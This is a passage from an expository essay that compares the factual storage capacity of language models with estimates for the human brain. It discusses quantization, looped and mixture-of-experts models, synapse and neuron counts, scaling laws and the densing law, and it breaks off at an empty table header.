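Engineers often shrink a model by rounding its weights to fewer bits. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding from 16 bits to 8 barely reduced how much information a model stored, but rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. They suggested that training at low precision from the start might work better.

*Linger and Lose* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) tested this with similar biographies. The table gives its results for models with about 27 million parameters, in bits of factual information per parameter. A ternary weight can take only three values, so it can hold at most 1.58 bits.

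| Precision | Trained at this precision, standard schedule | Trained at this precision, improved schedule | Rounded after training, best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1.72 | 1.64 | – |
| 8 bits | 1.59 | 1.68 | 1.71 |
| 4 bits | 1.00 | 1.23 | 0.17 |
| 3 bits | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Ternary | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0 |

The standard schedule gradually lowers the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights. Under it, models with ternary (three-valued) weights first stored facts, then appeared to lose most of them as the rate passed through a middle range. The improved schedule keeps the rate high until the last tenth of training, then lowers it. This forgetting is therefore partly a failure of training rather than a limit on what ternary weights can hold.

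Part of the apparent loss may also come from how storage was measured. The models never learned to predict the month of birth and became confidently wrong about it, and the formula for biographies subtracted this error from everything else they had stored. Their other predictions hardly changed. The improved schedule raised ternary storage by a factor of 2.7 according to that formula, but by a factor of only 1.2 according to Morris and colleagues' compression measure. Paudel and Sheshappanavar leave open how much knowledge the models actually lost.

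The results at 4 bits are easier to interpret. With the improved schedule, each 4-bit parameter stored 1.23 bits, compared with 1.64 for each 16-bit parameter. A file of a given size fits four times as many 4-bit parameters as 16-bit ones, so it could hold about three times as many facts. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) goes further and concludes that a fixed amount of memory is best used for more parameters at the lowest precision that trains stably. However, it judges models by how well they predict text, which can hide a loss of facts. Under the standard schedule, Paudel and Sheshappanavar's ternary model with 27 million parameters was only 1.6 times worse at prediction, although its measured storage was 11 times lower. Their table shows no further gain in facts per bit of space below 4 bits.

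Rounding also reduces word-for-word memory more than general ability. *Bits and Memories* (2026) measured how often models could reproduce passages exactly. In a model with 410 million parameters, rounding to 4 bits removed nearly three-quarters of this ability but a little under half of the model's general ability to predict text. Rounding to 8 bits removed almost none of either. Two copies of a model can therefore have the same number of parameters but very different amounts of memorized text.

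### Evidence from larger models

Filling a commercial model with random tokens would be too expensive, so evidence at that scale is indirect. Tan and colleagues trained an adapter with 1.15 million parameters on top of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The adapter stored 2.0 bits per parameter and was still improving when training ended. This shows that parameters added to a larger model store information at a similar rate, but it does not measure the capacity of the model's original 1.5 billion parameters.

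*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* covers a much wider range of model sizes. It scored 93 models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on questions about facts of increasing obscurity. The score rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, which accounted for 91% of the variation between models. Newer models did not score detectably higher for their size than older ones, although they had improved greatly at other tasks. This is good evidence that the number of parameters limits factual knowledge even in very large models. But the test measures the percentage of correct answers rather than bits, so it can't show whether models with a trillion parameters still store 2 bits per parameter. A model's score also predicts its size only to within a factor of about three in either direction.

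Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, which divide most of their parameters into blocks called experts and use only a few experts for each token. Allen-Zhu and Li tested models that used 8.8% of their parameters at a time. Storage per parameter fell by a factor of 1.3, whereas it would have fallen about elevenfold if only the parameters in use had counted. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores between mixture-of-experts models, and parameters in use explained 41%. For DeepSeek's V4 Pro, the total parameter count is therefore a better guide to storage than the much smaller number in use.

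### Reused layers, lookup tables and retrieval

A looped model passes its input through the same layers several times, which adds computation without adding parameters. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) repeated the biography experiment with models of 1 million to 40 million parameters and found that they stored about 2 bits per parameter whether they used one pass or four. Looping did help the models use what they had stored. On nested arithmetic problems with up to 24 operations, a three-layer model solved 11% of the longest problems in one pass and 92% in four. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), a general-purpose looped model did nearly as well in mathematics and reading comprehension as an ordinary model with 2.7 times as many parameters, but did worse on knowledge. Looping made parameter count a worse measure of what these models could do, though it remained a fair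 measure of how much they stored.

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests another design, which uses the last two or three tokens as an address for fetching stored numbers from a large lookup table. The team compared two models with 26.7 billion parameters each, one of which had 5.7 billion moved from its experts to a table. The table raised the score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, from 48.8% to 50.7%, and on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 50.9% to 55.9%. The team attributes the gains to early layers no longer having to recognize common names and phrases. Expanding the table to 18.5 billion parameters raised the TriviaQA score only to 51.8%, although the team thinks this model needed more training. These results give little reason to assume that a parameter in a table adds as much knowledge as one elsewhere, though they don't measure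 bits directly.

In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025) describe a model whose size is even harder to state. They attached a bank of 4.6 billion parameters, organized by topic, to a model with 160 million. For each question, the model fetches only about 18 million parameters from the bank, chosen to fit the topic. With the bank, its score on tests of specific knowledge rose from 34.1% to 40.3%, close to the 40.9% of an ordinary model with 410 million parameters.

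This system has 178 million parameters in use and about 4.8 billion in total. By the total count it is nearly 12 times as large as the ordinary model, yet it scored no better, so that count alone would have been a poor guide to the test scores. The tests may have missed much of what the bank held, since such memories helped most with rare facts. In a larger version, they raised accuracy on the atomic numbers of the least mentioned chemical elements from 17% to 83%.

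A model can also search a collection of documents and read the results before it answers. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters and let them search up to 20 billion tokens of text. At 17 bits per token, enough for a vocabulary of 131,000, 20 billion tokens take up 3.4 × 10¹¹ bits before compression. The largest model's weights would hold 6 × 10⁹ bits at 2 bits per parameter, less than a fiftieth as much. But a much smaller collection, with one token of text per parameter, typically gave 91% of the largest improvement.

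The team also let some models search the text they had trained on. This gave 72% to 92% of the benefit of searching new text, so the models had evidently failed to store much of their training data in a usable form. A model that can search documents can answer from text its weights don't hold, so its parameter count measures only part of the information available to it.

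## The storage figures side by side

A model with 10¹² parameters, about a third the size of Kimi K3, would have weights that take up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, or 2 terabytes, at 16 bits per parameter. At the rates found in training experiments, it could memorize 3.6 × 10¹² bits of random data or 2 × 10¹² bits of facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model of about this size could memorize every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, after 100 passes through the data.

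Estimates of the brain's storage are 4.7 × 10¹⁴ to 4.7 × 10¹⁵ bits from electron microscopy and about 10⁹ bits from memory tests. By the random-data measure, the model holds less than 1% as much as a brain if we use the microscopy estimate, or 3,600 times as much if we use the memory-test estimate. The table below pairs only figures that measure the same quantity.

| Quantity | Model with 10¹² parameters | Human brain | Model as a share of brain |
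|---|---|---|---|
| Physical storage bound | 1.6 × 10¹³ bits (16-bit weights) | 4.7 × 10¹⁴ to 4.7 × 10¹⁵ bits (synapse sizes) | 0.3% to 3% |
| Retrievable capacity, random data | 3.6 × 10¹² bits | No measurement; theory gives 3 × 10¹² to 2 × 10¹⁴ bits | 2% to 120%, from theory only |
| Retrievable capacity, facts | 2 × 10¹² bits | No measurement | Unknown |
| Demonstrated memory after ordinary learning | No measurement | About 10⁹ bits (memory tests) | Unknown |

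Only the physical bound has an empirical estimate for both the brain and the model, and it gives the brain about 30 to 300 times the model's storage capacity. The comparison is still uneven, because a chip can read every bit of a 16-bit weight exactly, whereas Bartol and colleagues counted only differences in synapse size that exceeded the usual mismatch between twin synapses. Storing the same model at 4 bits per parameter would increase the brain's lead to between 120 and 1,200 times, although the model would lose only part of its stored knowledge.

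Nobody could fill a person's memory with random data, because people take in information at only about 10 bits per second. At that rate, 3.6 × 10¹² bits would take about 17,000 years of 16-hour days. The brain's entry for random data therefore comes from theoretical networks, and we can't tell from them whether the model could hold slightly more than a brain or about a fiftieth as much.

There is no figure for the model's demonstrated memory. The estimate of 2 × 10¹² bits of facts assumes that each fact appears about 1,000 times in training, but many facts in ordinary training text appear far less often. With 100 exposures, Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiments gave only 1 bit per parameter, or 0.05 when most of the text was useless. At those rates, the model would retain 10¹² or 5 × 10¹⁰ bits of facts, which is 1,000 or 50 times Landauer's estimate for a person. A large model probably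 retains more facts than any one person, but these rates come from much smaller models, so how many more is a guess.

### Why 3.6 and 4.7 bits are not a match

The 3.6 bits in a parameter and the 4.7 bits in a synapse measure different things, so their closeness does not show that the two are roughly equivalent. *How much do language models memorize?* measured what trained models had retained, while Bartol and colleagues measured how much synapses could store. They did not recover any memories from the rats' synapses, although their paper begins by describing information in a computer as the number of bits it can store and recover.

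A synapse's 4.7-bit capacity is most comparable to the numerical precision of a model's weights. The nearest common format is 4 bits, and when Paudel and Sheshappanavar trained models at that precision, each parameter stored at most 1.23 bits of facts. A brain might likewise be able to recall much less than 4.7 bits per synapse.

The number of strengths a synapse can have is also in dispute. *From generative AI to the brain* cites two studies on this. One describes strengthening as all-or-none, which would mean 1 bit per synapse, and the other proposes about 10 synapse sizes, or 3.3 bits.

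Both figures also depend on the researchers' choices. The rat data give about 2.5 to 5.7 bits per synapse, depending on the definition. Tan and colleagues measured 3.95 ± 0.16 bits per parameter when they trained all the weights of a small model, but 3.40 ± 0.12 for a large adapter. Song and Ye measured 0.785 bits per parameter with a different task. With so many values, some are bound to coincide. Song and Ye's figure is within 1% of the 0.78 bits per synapse implied by the mouse cortex data, which is a much closer match than 3.6 and 4.7 but equally meaningless.

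Two figures for models can be confused in a similar way. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* describes 3.6 bits as a refinement of the earlier estimate of 2 bits, and combines them into a range of 2 to 4. That range is good enough for rough sizing, but the 3.6-bit figure measures storage of random tokens, so it does not make the 2-bit estimate of factual storage more precise.

### One ratio, different conclusions

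Most published comparisons count connections instead of bits. The best known comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who estimated in CBS News' *Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks of advanced AI* (2023) that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections and the brain about 100 trillion. Yet a chatbot knows far more than a person, which Hinton took to suggest that it has "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections". In a similar argument reported by Fortune (2023), he said that GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any single human.

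The storage figures support part of this argument. Landauer's 10⁹ bits, spread over 10¹⁴ synapses, come to 0.00001 bits per synapse. Even at the lowest rate from the biography experiments, 0.05 bits per parameter, a model stores 5,000 times as much per connection. Many synapses do things a chatbot doesn't need to do, such as controlling muscles. But even if only 1% of them held the kind of knowledge a chatbot has, the model would still store 50 times as much per connection.

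These figures don't show that the model learns better than the brain. If a person takes in 10 bits per second, a lifetime's intake is 1.7 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 0.00017 bits per synapse. At that rate, no learning method could fill the synapses any further in a lifetime. By Mordecki's figures, a model with 10¹² parameters trains on about 10 tokens per parameter, while a person has at least 100,000 synapses for every word encountered by adulthood. The model has a lot of data for its size and the brain has little, so a learning method that suits one may do badly in the other.

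Storage capacity doesn't measure how much a person or a model learns from a single example. Standing's students remembered about two-thirds of the photographs after one look at each, while the biography models had to be trained on each fact many times. The comparison is uneven because recognizing a photograph is easier than reciting a birth date, but it gives no reason to think that models learn more from each example. Hinton's conclusion holds if a better way of learning means fitting more knowledge into each connection, but the connection counts can't support a broader claim.

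Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, also compared training data in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*. He estimated that models were two to three orders of magnitude smaller than the brain, counting synapses, but trained on three to four orders of magnitude more data. He saw this as a sign that "the analogy to the brain is not quite right". By Mordecki's 2026 figures, the data gap has since grown to four to five orders of magnitude, even though the largest public models are now less than two orders of magnitude smaller than a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses.

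One possible explanation Amodei mentioned is that people also learn through their other senses. He asked how 10¹⁴ bits get into a brain and suggested that most of them come from images. Vision supplies more than enough if he meant bits that reach the brain, since one optic nerve could deliver almost 4 × 10¹⁶ bits during 18 years of 16-hour days. If he meant bits the brain retains, it may not retain that many. The synapses may have room for 10¹⁴ bits, but memory tests account for only about 10⁹.

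In a 2026 interview, Patel's *Dario Amodei*, Amodei returned to the puzzle and placed a model's initial training somewhere between human learning and human evolution, because a language model starts with random weights while a newborn's brain already has much of its wiring. Evolution cannot have supplied many bits compared with the figures in the table. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, so it can specify at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, about a three-hundredth of the factual information that the hypothetical model could store. But a few well-chosen bits, such as those that specify how the eyes connect to the visual cortex, could save an enormous amount of learning. Counting bits is therefore a poor way to test Amodei's suggestion, which may well be right.

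Wright and colleagues start from the same hundredfold ratio as Hinton but conclude nearly the opposite, that human-like intelligence may take far more than 10¹² parameters, perhaps even 10²¹. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 10²¹ parameters could memorize about 770,000 times as much as the highest total for synaptic storage. Storage can't explain why a model would need so many parameters, so the case for them depends entirely on how complex a neuron's processing is. In *AI versus the human brain*, Stone (2024) puts the brain at about 600 trillion synapses, 300 times his figure for ChatGPT-4's connections, but thinks competence is unlikely to depend on size alone.

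| Source | Synapses per model connection | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton, in CBS News | 100 | Models may have a better way of learning |
| Amodei, interviewed by Patel in 2023 | 100 to 1,000 | The analogy with the brain breaks down somewhere |
| Wright and colleagues | 100 | Human-like AI may need far more parameters |
| Stone | 300 | Size alone is unlikely to explain competence |

The ratio is compatible with all four conclusions, so it can't help anyone choose between them. Each relies on a further assumption about what the brain's extra connections are for.

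### Misquoted synapse figures

Sharma mistakes Bartol and colleagues' 4.7 bits per synapse for 4.7 states, then adopts a brain memory of about 10¹⁵ bytes, or 1,000 terabytes, which follows from neither figure. With the 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses that Sharma assumes, 4.7 states per synapse would give 28 to 280 terabytes, and 4.7 bits would give 59 to 590 terabytes.

Sharma offers the total only as an order-of-magnitude estimate and uses it once, in a footnote that compares a brain with all the data in the world. The danger is that other writers will copy the number because it appears right after a citation to a respected study.

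*Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) gives the brain 500 billion synapses, 200 times fewer than even the usual low estimate. The paper's arithmetic suggests a typing error. It assumes that neurons fire 0.7 times a second and that the brain uses 20 watts, and it reports about 20 trillion synaptic operations per second per watt. Those assumptions give 17.5 trillion with 500 trillion synapses, close to the published result, but only a thousandth of that with 500 billion. The efficiency estimate therefore still holds, but anyone who copied the synapse count would conclude that a model with 10¹² parameters has twice as many connections as a brain.

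### How much a rough comparison can settle

People who make these comparisons can reply that they need only rough equivalence. Sharma, for instance, calls the brain a rough yardstick for computing power and asks readers to trust the number of brain-equivalents only to within a factor of ten. On this view, we can tell that a brain is bigger than a model without knowing exactly how many parameters a synapse corresponds to.

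This is a good defence for some purposes. If a synapse were worth between 0.1 and 10 parameters, a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses would still be 10 to 1,000 times larger than the hypothetical model. The brain's lead in physical storage capacity is also fairly safe. Even at 0.78 bits per synapse, the lowest figure from microscopy, 10¹⁴ synapses could store about five times as much as the model's 16-bit weights. Even if Landauer's estimate were ten times too low, a model that retained 5 × 10¹⁰ bits of facts would still retain more than a person.

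The defence fails for retrievable capacity, because the theoretical range for the brain includes values both above and below the model's. It also fails for comparisons between rows of the table, because allowing for error doesn't make different quantities comparable. The highest and lowest brain figures differ by a factor of 4.7 million, mainly because one is an estimate of how much the synapses can store and the other is an estimate of how much people remember.

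Taking a middle value doesn't help either, because the midpoint depends only on the two figures chosen and doesn't measure anything about a brain. On a logarithmic scale, the point halfway between 10⁹ and 4.7 × 10¹⁵ bits is 2.2 × 10¹² bits. The hypothetical model could store almost exactly that much in facts, but this match doesn't show that AI has drawn level with human memory.

### Whether a synapse is like a parameter

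A more basic objection is that synapses and parameters differ in kind, so there may be no way to convert one into the other, even roughly. A weight multiplies its input by the same number every time, whereas a synapse's effect depends on how recently and how often it has been active. Bartol and colleagues note that during a burst of pulses, unreliable synapses temporarily become much more effective, while reliable ones quickly weaken. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), which tries to express human brains in units of computer processing, notes that a neuron's output can also depend on the exact timing of signals and on the surrounding chemistry, and is partly random.

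Stone adds that an artificial neuron keeps no trace of earlier inputs, and that ChatGPT stops when a conversation ends, while a brain stays active. The point about earlier inputs is fair for a single artificial neuron but less true of a whole language model, which keeps earlier parts of a conversation in its key-value cache and uses them to process what comes next.

A language model also applies the same weights to every token it reads, whereas a brain has to build many copies of the same circuit. Suppose, for illustration, that every distinct connection in the brain existed in 1,000 copies. Then 10¹⁴ synapses would amount to only 10¹¹ distinct connections, a tenth of the model's parameter count. The complexity of neurons, by contrast, raises the number of parameters a synapse is worth, and Wright and colleagues' highest figure implies 10 million per synapse. Together, these adjustments allow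 a synapse to be worth anything from a thousandth of a parameter to 10 million parameters, a range far too wide to support the defence of rough equivalence.

Unlike models, brains never stop changing. Olin-Ammentorp describes human learning over timescales from seconds to years, while a model needs retraining that takes a lot of computation to learn anything permanently. A smaller round of extra training takes 0.1% to 1% of the original computation, but erases some of what was learned before. Synapses also change when there is nothing to learn, whereas the weights in a model's file don't drift. *Energetics of stochastic BCM type synaptic plasticity and storing of accurate information* explains that the number of receptors on a spine fluctuates, which can erase stored information unless the cell uses energy to counteract it.

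A brain has to keep old memories while new ones arrive, and Barrett and van Rossum showed how much this can reduce storage capacity when synapses have a limited range. The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter comes from models that were trained repeatedly on one fixed dataset and then stopped learning. A closer match to a brain's situation would be the amount a model retains from old data while it trains on a steady stream of new data.

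We can still compare what brains and models can do, just as we can compare a library with a hard disk by the number of books each holds, even though they store them differently. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) compares memory this way rather than by matching anatomy. It considers where each system represents information, how a partial cue brings back the rest, how new information gets in, and what happens when an experimenter interferes. It also notes that models have no memories of events they have lived through.

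*Statistical mechanics of episodic memory in LLMs* (2026) calculates how many parameters two types of network need to store a sequence of events. In classical recurrent networks, the number of parameters needed for each link between events grows in proportion to the length of the sequence. In a language model that gives each episode its own small adapter, the number per link stays constant. Making the sequence ten times longer takes 100 times as many parameters in the classical network but only ten times as many with adapters. The theory covers adapters on just one layer of a model and doesn't measure any brain. But if a network's design can change the number of parameters needed for a memory this much, a count of connections is a poor guide to how much the network stores.

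The functional reply therefore justifies comparing performance on a shared task, but not comparing synapse counts with parameter counts, because those are counts of parts. A proper test would give people and models the same material and questions, and convert their scores into bits in the same way.

The experimenter would still have to decide what counts as the model's memory. A person who reads a page and answers questions the next day relies on changes in the brain. A model can answer with the page still in its context and no change to its weights. Amodei places this learning from context between a person's short-term and long-term learning. The model may answer almost perfectly if the experimenter leaves the page in its context. The biography experiments suggest that it may remember very little if the experimenter instead trains it on the page once and then clears the context.

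## Whether storage or size predicts capability

Even if a brain can store a hundred times as much as a model, we can infer that it is more capable only if capability grows with storage or with a simpler measure of size, such as the number of neurons or parameters. Most of the evidence is observational. Researchers can't double a crow's neurons without changing anything else about the bird, and different companies' models differ in much more than size. Researchers can vary size almost on its own only by training a series of models in the same way.

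### Neuron counts across species

Large animals tend to have large brains, so biologists have often compared species by the encephalization quotient, an animal's brain size relative to what is typical for its body size. Humans score seven compared with other mammals and three compared with other primates, according to *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition*. But the quotient's ranking of capuchin monkeys and gorillas does not match their abilities.

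The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counted neurons instead. People seemed to have the most, and she suggested that this might explain their abilities, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* (2013). *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) then reported that an African elephant has 257 billion neurons, three times the human average.

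Elephants have more neurons than people, so the total number can't explain why people outperform them. But 251 billion of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. That leaves about 6 billion for the cortex and everything else, while people have about 16 billion in the cortex alone. People therefore rank higher by cortical neurons, but the elephant is weak evidence for that measure because researchers shifted their emphasis from the whole brain to the cortex after counting the elephant's neurons.

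Whales are harder to place because estimates of their neuron counts conflict. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* describes the number of neurons in the pallium (the cortex in mammals, and the matching region in other vertebrates) as the strongest anatomical correlate of cognition. It estimates that the minke whale has about a third of the 8 to 9 billion cortical neurons of a gorilla or orangutan, which would place it between monkeys and great apes. In 2007, Eriksen and Pakkenberg estimated 12.8 billion for the minke whale, more than four times as many, which would place it almost level with humans. A 2014 study estimated 37 billion for the long-finned pilot whale, more than twice the human figure. There is too little solid evidence on how whales' behaviour compares with that of apes to settle where whales belong.

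Neuron counts predict the abilities of crows and their relatives better than brain size does. Olkowicz and colleagues found in 2016 that a raven has about 1.2 billion neurons in its pallium, about as many as a capuchin monkey, though its brain weighs about a quarter as much. Ravens have also matched great apes on a test of self-control, although apes have about seven times as many pallial neurons. The ravens made no mistakes, so the test may have been too easy to reveal a difference. Birds' neurons are also small and tightly packed. *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes* lists packing density, the distance between neurons, the number of connections and the speed of signals as other influences on how much information a brain can process.

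Stone uses bees to argue that competence is unlikely to depend purely on size, and estimates that a bee's brain has around 100,000 neurons. *Arthropod spatial cognition* gives a figure of about 810,000 for a honeybee worker, including about 430,000 in regions that process vision. His argument still holds with the higher figure, since some of the smallest insects fly, mate and search for hosts with 10,000 brain cells or fewer, and in one species of wasp only 215 brain neurons have a nucleus. These insects show that some complicated behaviour needs very few neurons, but no insect learns mathematics, so they don't show how many neurons that takes.

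| Animal | Neurons in whole brain | Neurons in cortex or pallium |
|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 257 billion | At most about 6 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Gorilla, orangutan | About 30 billion | 8 to 9 billion |
| Minke whale | – | About 3 billion, or 12.8 billion in the 2007 study |
| Raven | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Honeybee | 0.0008 billion | No pallium |

*The evolution of quantitative sensitivity* reports that both self-control and an aggregate score of cognitive ability correlate strongly with absolute brain size across species. But *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* finds that in primates, body size appears to predict ability even better than brain size does. Large primates also tend to live longer and grow up more slowly, so the correlation with brain size may partly reflect other traits. The same paper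 warns that the data on ability are neither accurate nor comprehensive. Related species also resemble each other because they share ancestors, so 20 species of monkey provide much less evidence than 20 independent cases would.

Comparing animals of one species removes many of these confounders, but the results are mixed. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, a critique of neuron counts as a measure of ability, reviews the evidence. Guppies bred for larger or smaller brains showed the expected link between neurons and performance. Selective breeding is close to an experiment, although it can change other traits too. A study of laboratory mice found no such link. In people, indirect measures of neuron number from brain anatomy correlate moderately with ability, with marked differences between the sexes.

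Neuron counts also do not measure storage, because two species with equal counts could have different numbers of synapses per neuron. Even a perfect correlation between neuron count and ability would therefore be only indirect evidence about storage.

### Losing synapses or half the cortex

Children lose synapses as their abilities grow. In 1979 the neurologist Peter Huttenlocher counted synapses in samples of frontal cortex from people of different ages. Synapse density peaked at one to two years of age, at about 50% above the adult average, and then declined until about 16. Density therefore falls by a third from its peak, but the brain grows somewhat over the same years, so the total number of synapses falls by less.

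This is good evidence that having more synapses does not by itself make a person more able. But age brings many other changes, including experience and better insulation of axons, which speeds up signals. The decline also does not show that losing synapses is harmless. The developing brain seems to remove connections selectively, and in theoretical models a network can discard many unneeded synapses without forgetting anything. In Alzheimer's disease, ability falls as synapses disappear, although the disease also does much other damage.

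A more drastic loss occurs when surgeons remove or disconnect one cerebral hemisphere to treat severe epilepsy, usually in a child. The patient loses about 8 billion neurons. That is half the total if the anchor is the cortex, but less than a tenth if it is the whole brain, because the operation spares the cerebellum.

In a 2022 study, Granovetter and colleagues tested how well patients with one remaining hemisphere recognized faces and words. Face recognition normally depends more on the right hemisphere, and word recognition more on the left. Patients averaged above 80% correct on both tasks, whichever hemisphere they had, but did significantly worse than people with both hemispheres. Patients also usually lose half their field of view and fine control of one hand.

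The removed hemisphere was already diseased, often from birth, so some of its functions may have moved to the other side before the operation. Surgery can also stop seizures that were interfering with learning, and patients who can sit through a study may be among the more able. The results show that half a cortex can support language and recognition fairly well if it takes over early, but not what a healthy second half would have added. Even if it added nothing, the anchor would only halve, a small change given that estimates of the synapse count differ tenfold.

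### How size lowers a model's prediction error

Researchers can train models of different sizes on the same kind of text, with the same design and methods, and measure how well each one predicts text it has not seen. The results follow a scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average prediction error per token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is not perfectly predictable. The other two terms are the errors due to limited size and limited data. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) still calls it the prevailing view that models improve steadily with size, given enough data.

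Hoffmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind fitted this formula in 2022 and obtained E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The table below uses these values for a trillion training tokens. Error is in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits).

| Parameters | Error due to limited size | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 0.35 | 2.22 |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.16 | 2.03 |
| 10¹¹ | 0.07 | 1.94 |
| 10¹² | 0.03 | 1.90 |

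Each tenfold increase in parameters divides the size term by 2.2, so the improvements keep shrinking. At 10¹² parameters, ten times as many parameters would lower the error by 0.02, while ten times as much text would lower it by 0.09. Going from 10¹² to 10¹⁴ parameters, the usual low estimate of the brain's synapse count, would lower it by less than 0.03. This calculation is only an illustration, because 10¹⁴ parameters is far outside the range of models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, and small reductions in error can matter a lot for what a model can do. But matching the brain's synapse count has no special significance in this formula, since the error falls smoothly as parameters increase.

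Experiments therefore show that size does predict something. But Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* that the constants shift whenever the design or the training data change. Even a 2024 reanalysis of Hoffmann and colleagues' own results gave somewhat different values.

### Facts need parameters, reasoning needs more than that

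Prediction error is an average over everything in the text, and different abilities respond differently to model size. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine levels of computation. Training computation is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so if computation is fixed, a larger model has to train on less text. At a given level of computation, the best model for answering factual questions was larger and trained on less text than the best model for writing code, which the team used as a stand-in for reasoning.

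The original training data contained almost three times as much factual text as code, which might have explained the difference, so the team varied the proportions at the lowest level of compute. A higher proportion of code raised the best model size for coding, but at equal proportions the best size was still larger for factual questions. Roberts and colleagues suggest that this is because facts are harder to compress than code.

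Nakamura and colleagues found a sharper contrast in mixture-of-experts models. They trained every model on the same 125 billion tokens and added experts while keeping the number used per token constant. Scores on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, kept rising with total parameters. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose and then fell, even though the larger models were still better at predicting their training text. Mathematics performance was best at around 20 training tokens per parameter, or about 6 billion parameters for this amount of data.

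Part of the decline comes from the experiment's design, because the amount of text was fixed and every added parameter reduced the text per parameter. Computation also mattered, since among models with the same training error, those that used more experts per token did better at mathematics.

Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) proved in *Mixture of Parrots* that a mixture-of-experts model whose experts are too narrow cannot solve some problems about networks of points and links, however many experts it has. A slightly wider ordinary model can solve them easily, so the narrow model can fail despite having far more parameters and storage. In their experiments, adding experts kept improving memorization, while reasoning levelled off.

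### The 174-trillion-parameter run of 2022

Parameter count is a poor measure of capability, because by that measure a machine would have reached human level years ago. In 2022 the South China Morning Post's *China supercomputer achieves global first brain scale AI model* reported that scientists had used a new Sunway supercomputer to train BaGuaLu, a model with 174 trillion parameters. The article reported that no earlier model had rivalled the brain's synapse count, and described BaGuaLu as being as sophisticated as a human brain.

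The team claimed less in its own paper, which is about the speed of BaGuaLu, a system for training very large mixture-of-experts models on a supercomputer. The system trained models with 14.5 trillion parameters at over 10¹⁸ operations per second, and the team reported that it could train one with 174 trillion. This was impressive engineering, but it was not a test of what a model of that size could do, and the team did not show the largest model matching people at anything.

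Fully training such a model, however, would have required 3.5 × 10¹⁵ tokens, at 20 tokens for each of its 174 trillion parameters. That is about 350 times as much text as Mordecki estimates that large models train on today. Without that text, the model would have made little use of most of its parameters. Kimi K3, released four years later, has about a sixtieth as many parameters.

### Fewer parameters for the same score

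The number of parameters needed for a given test score has fallen quickly. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured this with what they call capability density. They trained a series of small reference models and used them, along with some existing models, to estimate how scores rise with size. For any other model, they then calculated how many parameters a reference model would need for the same score:

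density = parameters the reference model would need / parameters the model has

A model with 2 billion parameters that scores as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. Xiao and colleagues calculated the density of 29 openly available models using five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, the 2.4-billion-parameter MiniCPM, from February 2024, matched or beat Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model from four months earlier. The version of the paper published in 2025 covers 51 models and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months between February 2023 and April 2025, according to the Tsinghua University article *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

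A model's density depends on its training data as well as its design. The calculation assumes that reference models train on a trillion tokens, so a company can raise a model's density just by training it on more text. Companies may also train on material that resembles the tests, which would raise density too.

The rate may not describe typical progress either. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* repeats a common illustration that a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter one from 2023. That is a tenfold reduction in size over at least two years, but halving every 3.5 months would produce more than a hundredfold reduction in two years. Either the newer model is much better than the older one, or the law's rate is too high for this comparison.

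*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that models reaching a given score have become smaller, and attributes this about equally to methods that all companies share and methods particular to one company. It compares Google's Flan-UL2 with Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which reached about the same score with a fiftieth of the training computation. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and retraining what was left, which shows that a small model can get part of its ability from a larger one. The figure of a fiftieth appears to cover only the retraining.

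The benefit of better methods also depends on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that these methods made training 22,000 times more efficient over ten years, but finds that the gain could be as little as 20-fold at a very small scale. This dependence makes it hard to separate the contributions of methods and scale.

The decline is much clearer for reasoning than for facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* compared published scores on four well-known tests with the sizes of openly available models. The last column shows the gains for models of the same size.

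| Test | What it mostly measures | Models | Variation in scores explained by size | Gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
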